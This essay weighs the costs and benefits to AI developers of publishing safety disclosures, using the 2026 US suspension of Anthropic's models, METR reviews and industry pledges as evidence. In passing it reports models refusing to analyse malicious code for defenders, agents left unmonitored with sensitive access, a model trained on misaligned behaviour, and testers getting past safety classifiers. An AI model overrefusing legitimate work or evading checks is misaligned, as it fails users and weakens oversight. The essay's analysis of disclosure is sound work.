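Research on corporate ratings suggests that publishing more does not bring a company's critics into agreement. *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2022) examined ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance record and found that rating agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. The pattern also held when new rules forced companies to disclose, which makes it less likely that it arose because controversial companies chose to publish more. The agencies disagreed more about outcomes than about policies, and disclosure also increased disagreement about outcomes more.

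Greater disagreement was associated with more volatile share prices and a lower chance of raising outside finance. Difficulty raising finance would hurt an AI developer that needs billions of dollars for computing power, though the study does not prove that the disagreement caused the difference in financing.

Something similar may be happening with Anthropic. Reviewers have little to disagree about when a company discloses nothing, so they can simply give it an F. Anthropic's August risk report gave them 186 pages to examine. ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights an eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers for chemical and biological requests, while SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) leads with an unreleased model. METR focused on whether the report's evidence supported its ratings.

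### The June 2026 withdrawal

Government restrictions could harm a company far more than a bad review. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended under an export-control directive that cited national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the order to 12 June. The order covered Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which became available again on 1 July.

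In the same month, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that Silicon Valley figures praised the model and compared its work as an agent with that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, while the Trump administration was still debating how to release the two Anthropic models. Zhipu's model spread freely though the company had published little, while Anthropic, which had published a very long system card, had its best models taken off the market.

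The two companies differ in where they are based and in what their models can do, as well as in how much they disclose, so comparing them does not show that Washington punished Anthropic for its candour.

| Model | Developer's country | Among the most capable in mid-2026? | Developer publishes long safety documents? | US restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | United States | yes | yes | withdrawn for almost three weeks |
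| OpenAI's Sol | United States | yes | yes | restricted later |
| Anthropic's less capable models | United States | no | yes | none reported |
| GLM-5.2 | China | no | no | none reported |

Jurisdiction is enough to explain why GLM-5.2 stayed available. The Commerce Department can order an American company to stop offering a model, but it cannot order a company in Beijing to do so or recall copies that people have already downloaded. It could have tried to stop American companies from using GLM-5.2, but the model would still have spread elsewhere. The department would have faced the same limits if Zhipu had published a detailed system card.

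Capability best explains which American models the government restricted. Anthropic also publishes system cards for its less capable models, but the June order did not restrict them. If candour had prompted the order, it is hard to see why it covered only the two most powerful models. GLM-5.2 was also much weaker than Anthropic's best model in CAISI's test of exploit writing, so the government might not have restricted it even if Zhipu were an American company.

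Disclosure could still have played a part. Anthropic had publicised that an earlier Mythos model could find thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. That may have alarmed officials sooner, or made it harder for them to do nothing. But the government had other ways to learn what the models could do, since CAISI tests American models with their developers' cooperation.

The table has no highly capable American model from a developer that publishes little, so it cannot separate the effect of disclosure from the effects of jurisdiction and capability. xAI comes closest, but its models do not lead the field. OpenAI's Sol does not fit because OpenAI also publishes at length. Hiscott and colleagues report that the White House has decided not to release its framework for evaluating frontier models, so outsiders cannot check the government's criteria either. On the available evidence,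 jurisdiction and capability are enough to explain the June episode, though disclosure may have affected its timing.

Restrictions of this kind could discourage disclosure even if the Commerce Department imposed them for other reasons. A company that saw Anthropic lose its two best products for almost three weeks may well say less about its next model's hacking skills.

### Lawsuits

There is much less evidence on lawsuits. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, over chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves. These claims concern users' conversations with chatbots, and no one appears to have sued a developer yet mainly over the test results in a system card.

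In court, a plaintiff could quote a system card to show that the company knew about a flaw and released the model anyway, and the company could quote it to show that it had warned people. Keeping a test result private offers limited protection in the United States, where a court can order a company to hand over relevant internal documents. A company that never ran the test has no result to hand over, so fear of lawsuits, if it affects behaviour, may discourage testing more than publishing. That would be worse for everyone, including the assessors.

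The legal risk will probably grow for Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026. Shareholders of listed American companies can sue over misleading statements, so a sentence like the one in the withdrawn letter to Congress could lead to an expensive lawsuit. Lawyers will presumably read the next risk report closely, and they may make it more accurate or just vaguer.

### Help to competitors

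Companies withhold information for fear of helping rivals. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe them in general terms, but readers cannot check most of the evidence for the estimate.

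Anthropic's general position, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that some safety information would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The company's answer is to show such material to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, assess item by item what companies risk by disclosing information about the models they use in their own research. A company that reveals how it divides its computing power may give away its research strategy or alert rivals to a new training run. If it reveals a large shift towards internal use, rivals may feel pressure to speed up their own automated research, which would harm the public as well as the company. Charnock and colleagues think companies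 can avoid most of these harms by publishing summaries, delaying some details until after release, and giving the rest to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality. They concede that summaries would not spare a company embarrassment if a regulator or auditor found its practices alarming.

Nobody has documented a case in which a rival caught up because of something in a system card. This may be because companies remove the valuable parts before publishing. Some disclosures also make rivals safer rather than faster. Other developers can learn from Google's account of its training error what can happen when a penalty reaches a model's written reasoning. If DeepSeek avoids the same mistake as a result, Google will have helped a competitor while losing very little.

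The disadvantages of disclosure leave global assessments missing evidence from the most open companies. The International AI Safety Report could cite METR's estimate but could not verify the data behind it.

### What disclosers gain

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the Future of Life Institute's safety rankings and are also leaders in capability, so openness has not stopped them from building the best models. This does not show that openness takes few resources, because rich companies can better afford both long documents and frontier training runs.

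Disclosure can improve critics' opinion of a company. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of Anthropic's conduct, thought better of the company after reading its August report because it volunteered alarming facts. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* has headings on a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour and on unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. An outsider would have had almost no chance of discovering either.

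Outside scrutiny also finds problems while a company can still fix them. A company that stays silent avoids bad headlines but has to find its flaws itself. Charnock and colleagues point out that government testers found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. OpenAI got a 61-page internal report from its three weeks with Rein and Kaufman.

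The evidence on customers is weaker, and some of it points the other way. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. Their developers publish little about safety, and users do not seem to mind. But OpenRouter attracts software developers who compare prices, so its usage may not reflect the choices of banks or hospitals, which have more reason to ask for documentation. Hall also reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate the OpenAI agents' attack because American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code. The American companies lost some business because of their safeguards rather than their disclosure, since a company could keep the same restrictions and publish nothing about them.

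The same distinction matters for Amodei's defence of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reprints. Amodei lists things the company did in the past year that helped safety and cost it money, including its extensive reports and cards. Most items on the list are other sacrifices, such as aggressive filters on biology questions and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Amodei gives no separate figure for the reports, and has an interest in describing Anthropic's record as costly.

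The main benefit of openness to a company may be influence over the rules. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in California's SB 53. Anthropic already published the kinds of document that the law requires, so the law created little new work for it but more for less open rivals. Several companies have since signed a White House accord in which they promise to work with independent evaluators, as Anthropic was already doing. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top". A competitor might say that Anthropic is writing the rules to suit itself, and both could be true.

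### Whether companies have started to publish less

The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided promises to pause on their own if their models approach a dangerous threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. One of the institute's reviewers called the general trend a "moving goalpost".

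These pledges are about what a company will do, and a company can weaken them while publishing more than ever. In 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitments, but it also published two risk reports covering all its models and let METR into its offices. The weakened pledges are good evidence that companies fear falling behind, but they do little to show that publishing has hurt anyone.

Safety promises that depend on what competitors do could reduce disclosure later. A firm promise to stop if a test result crosses a threshold gives outsiders a reason to demand that result. If the promise depends on competitors, the company can answer that the result would not have changed its decision, which weakens the case for publishing it.

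xAI's failure to answer the institute's survey for the first time looks more like a retreat from disclosure. Its overall grade fell from a D to an F in the same edition. The F cannot have caused the silence, because the companies answered or declined before the reviewers graded them, but the earlier D might have. A company that answers a long questionnaire and gets a D may reasonably wonder why it bothered. It may also have been short of staff or have changed its priorities, and xAI has given no public reason that would settle the matter.

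The fall in transparency scores between 2024 and 2025 fits the idea of a retreat somewhat better, because Meta's and Mistral's scores dropped so far. But those scores mostly cover data, computing power and business practices, where competition is the most likely motive for secrecy. On catastrophic risk, the leading American companies published more in 2026 than before, though laws such as SB 53 now require some of this disclosure.

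### Data that would settle the question

The cost of bad publicity is the easiest to measure. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers can check whether they fall when METR publishes a critical review, and whether they fall further than other AI companies' shares that day. Google and Meta are already listed, but their advertising businesses are so large that a safety report would barely move their share prices. Sales figures from before and after an incident would be better evidence, but only the companies have them.

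A fair comparison also needs incidents of similar severity at companies that disclose and companies that don't. Researchers could use tests that anyone can run, such as those measuring how often jailbreaks succeed, and compare how much press coverage companies received for equally bad results. If Anthropic got more bad press than xAI for the same failure rate, that would be direct evidence of a penalty for openness or for fame. Companies could help by publishing how many transcripts they searched as well as how many incidents they found.

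The most useful document for judging whether disclosure leads to government restrictions would be the reasoning behind the June order. Disclosure mattered if officials relied on Anthropic's system card, but probably not if they relied on CAISI's tests or on intelligence about foreign hackers. If that reasoning is unavailable, the next highly capable American model from a company that publishes little will be informative, because it would fill the gap in the table.

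New disclosure laws offer something closer to an experiment, as they did for the study of corporate ratings. Researchers could compare funding, lawsuits and press coverage over time for companies just above and just below SB 53's revenue threshold. There may be too few of these companies for firm conclusions, but researchers would still learn more from a handful forced to publish for the first time than from another year of watching Anthropic, which would probably have published anyway.
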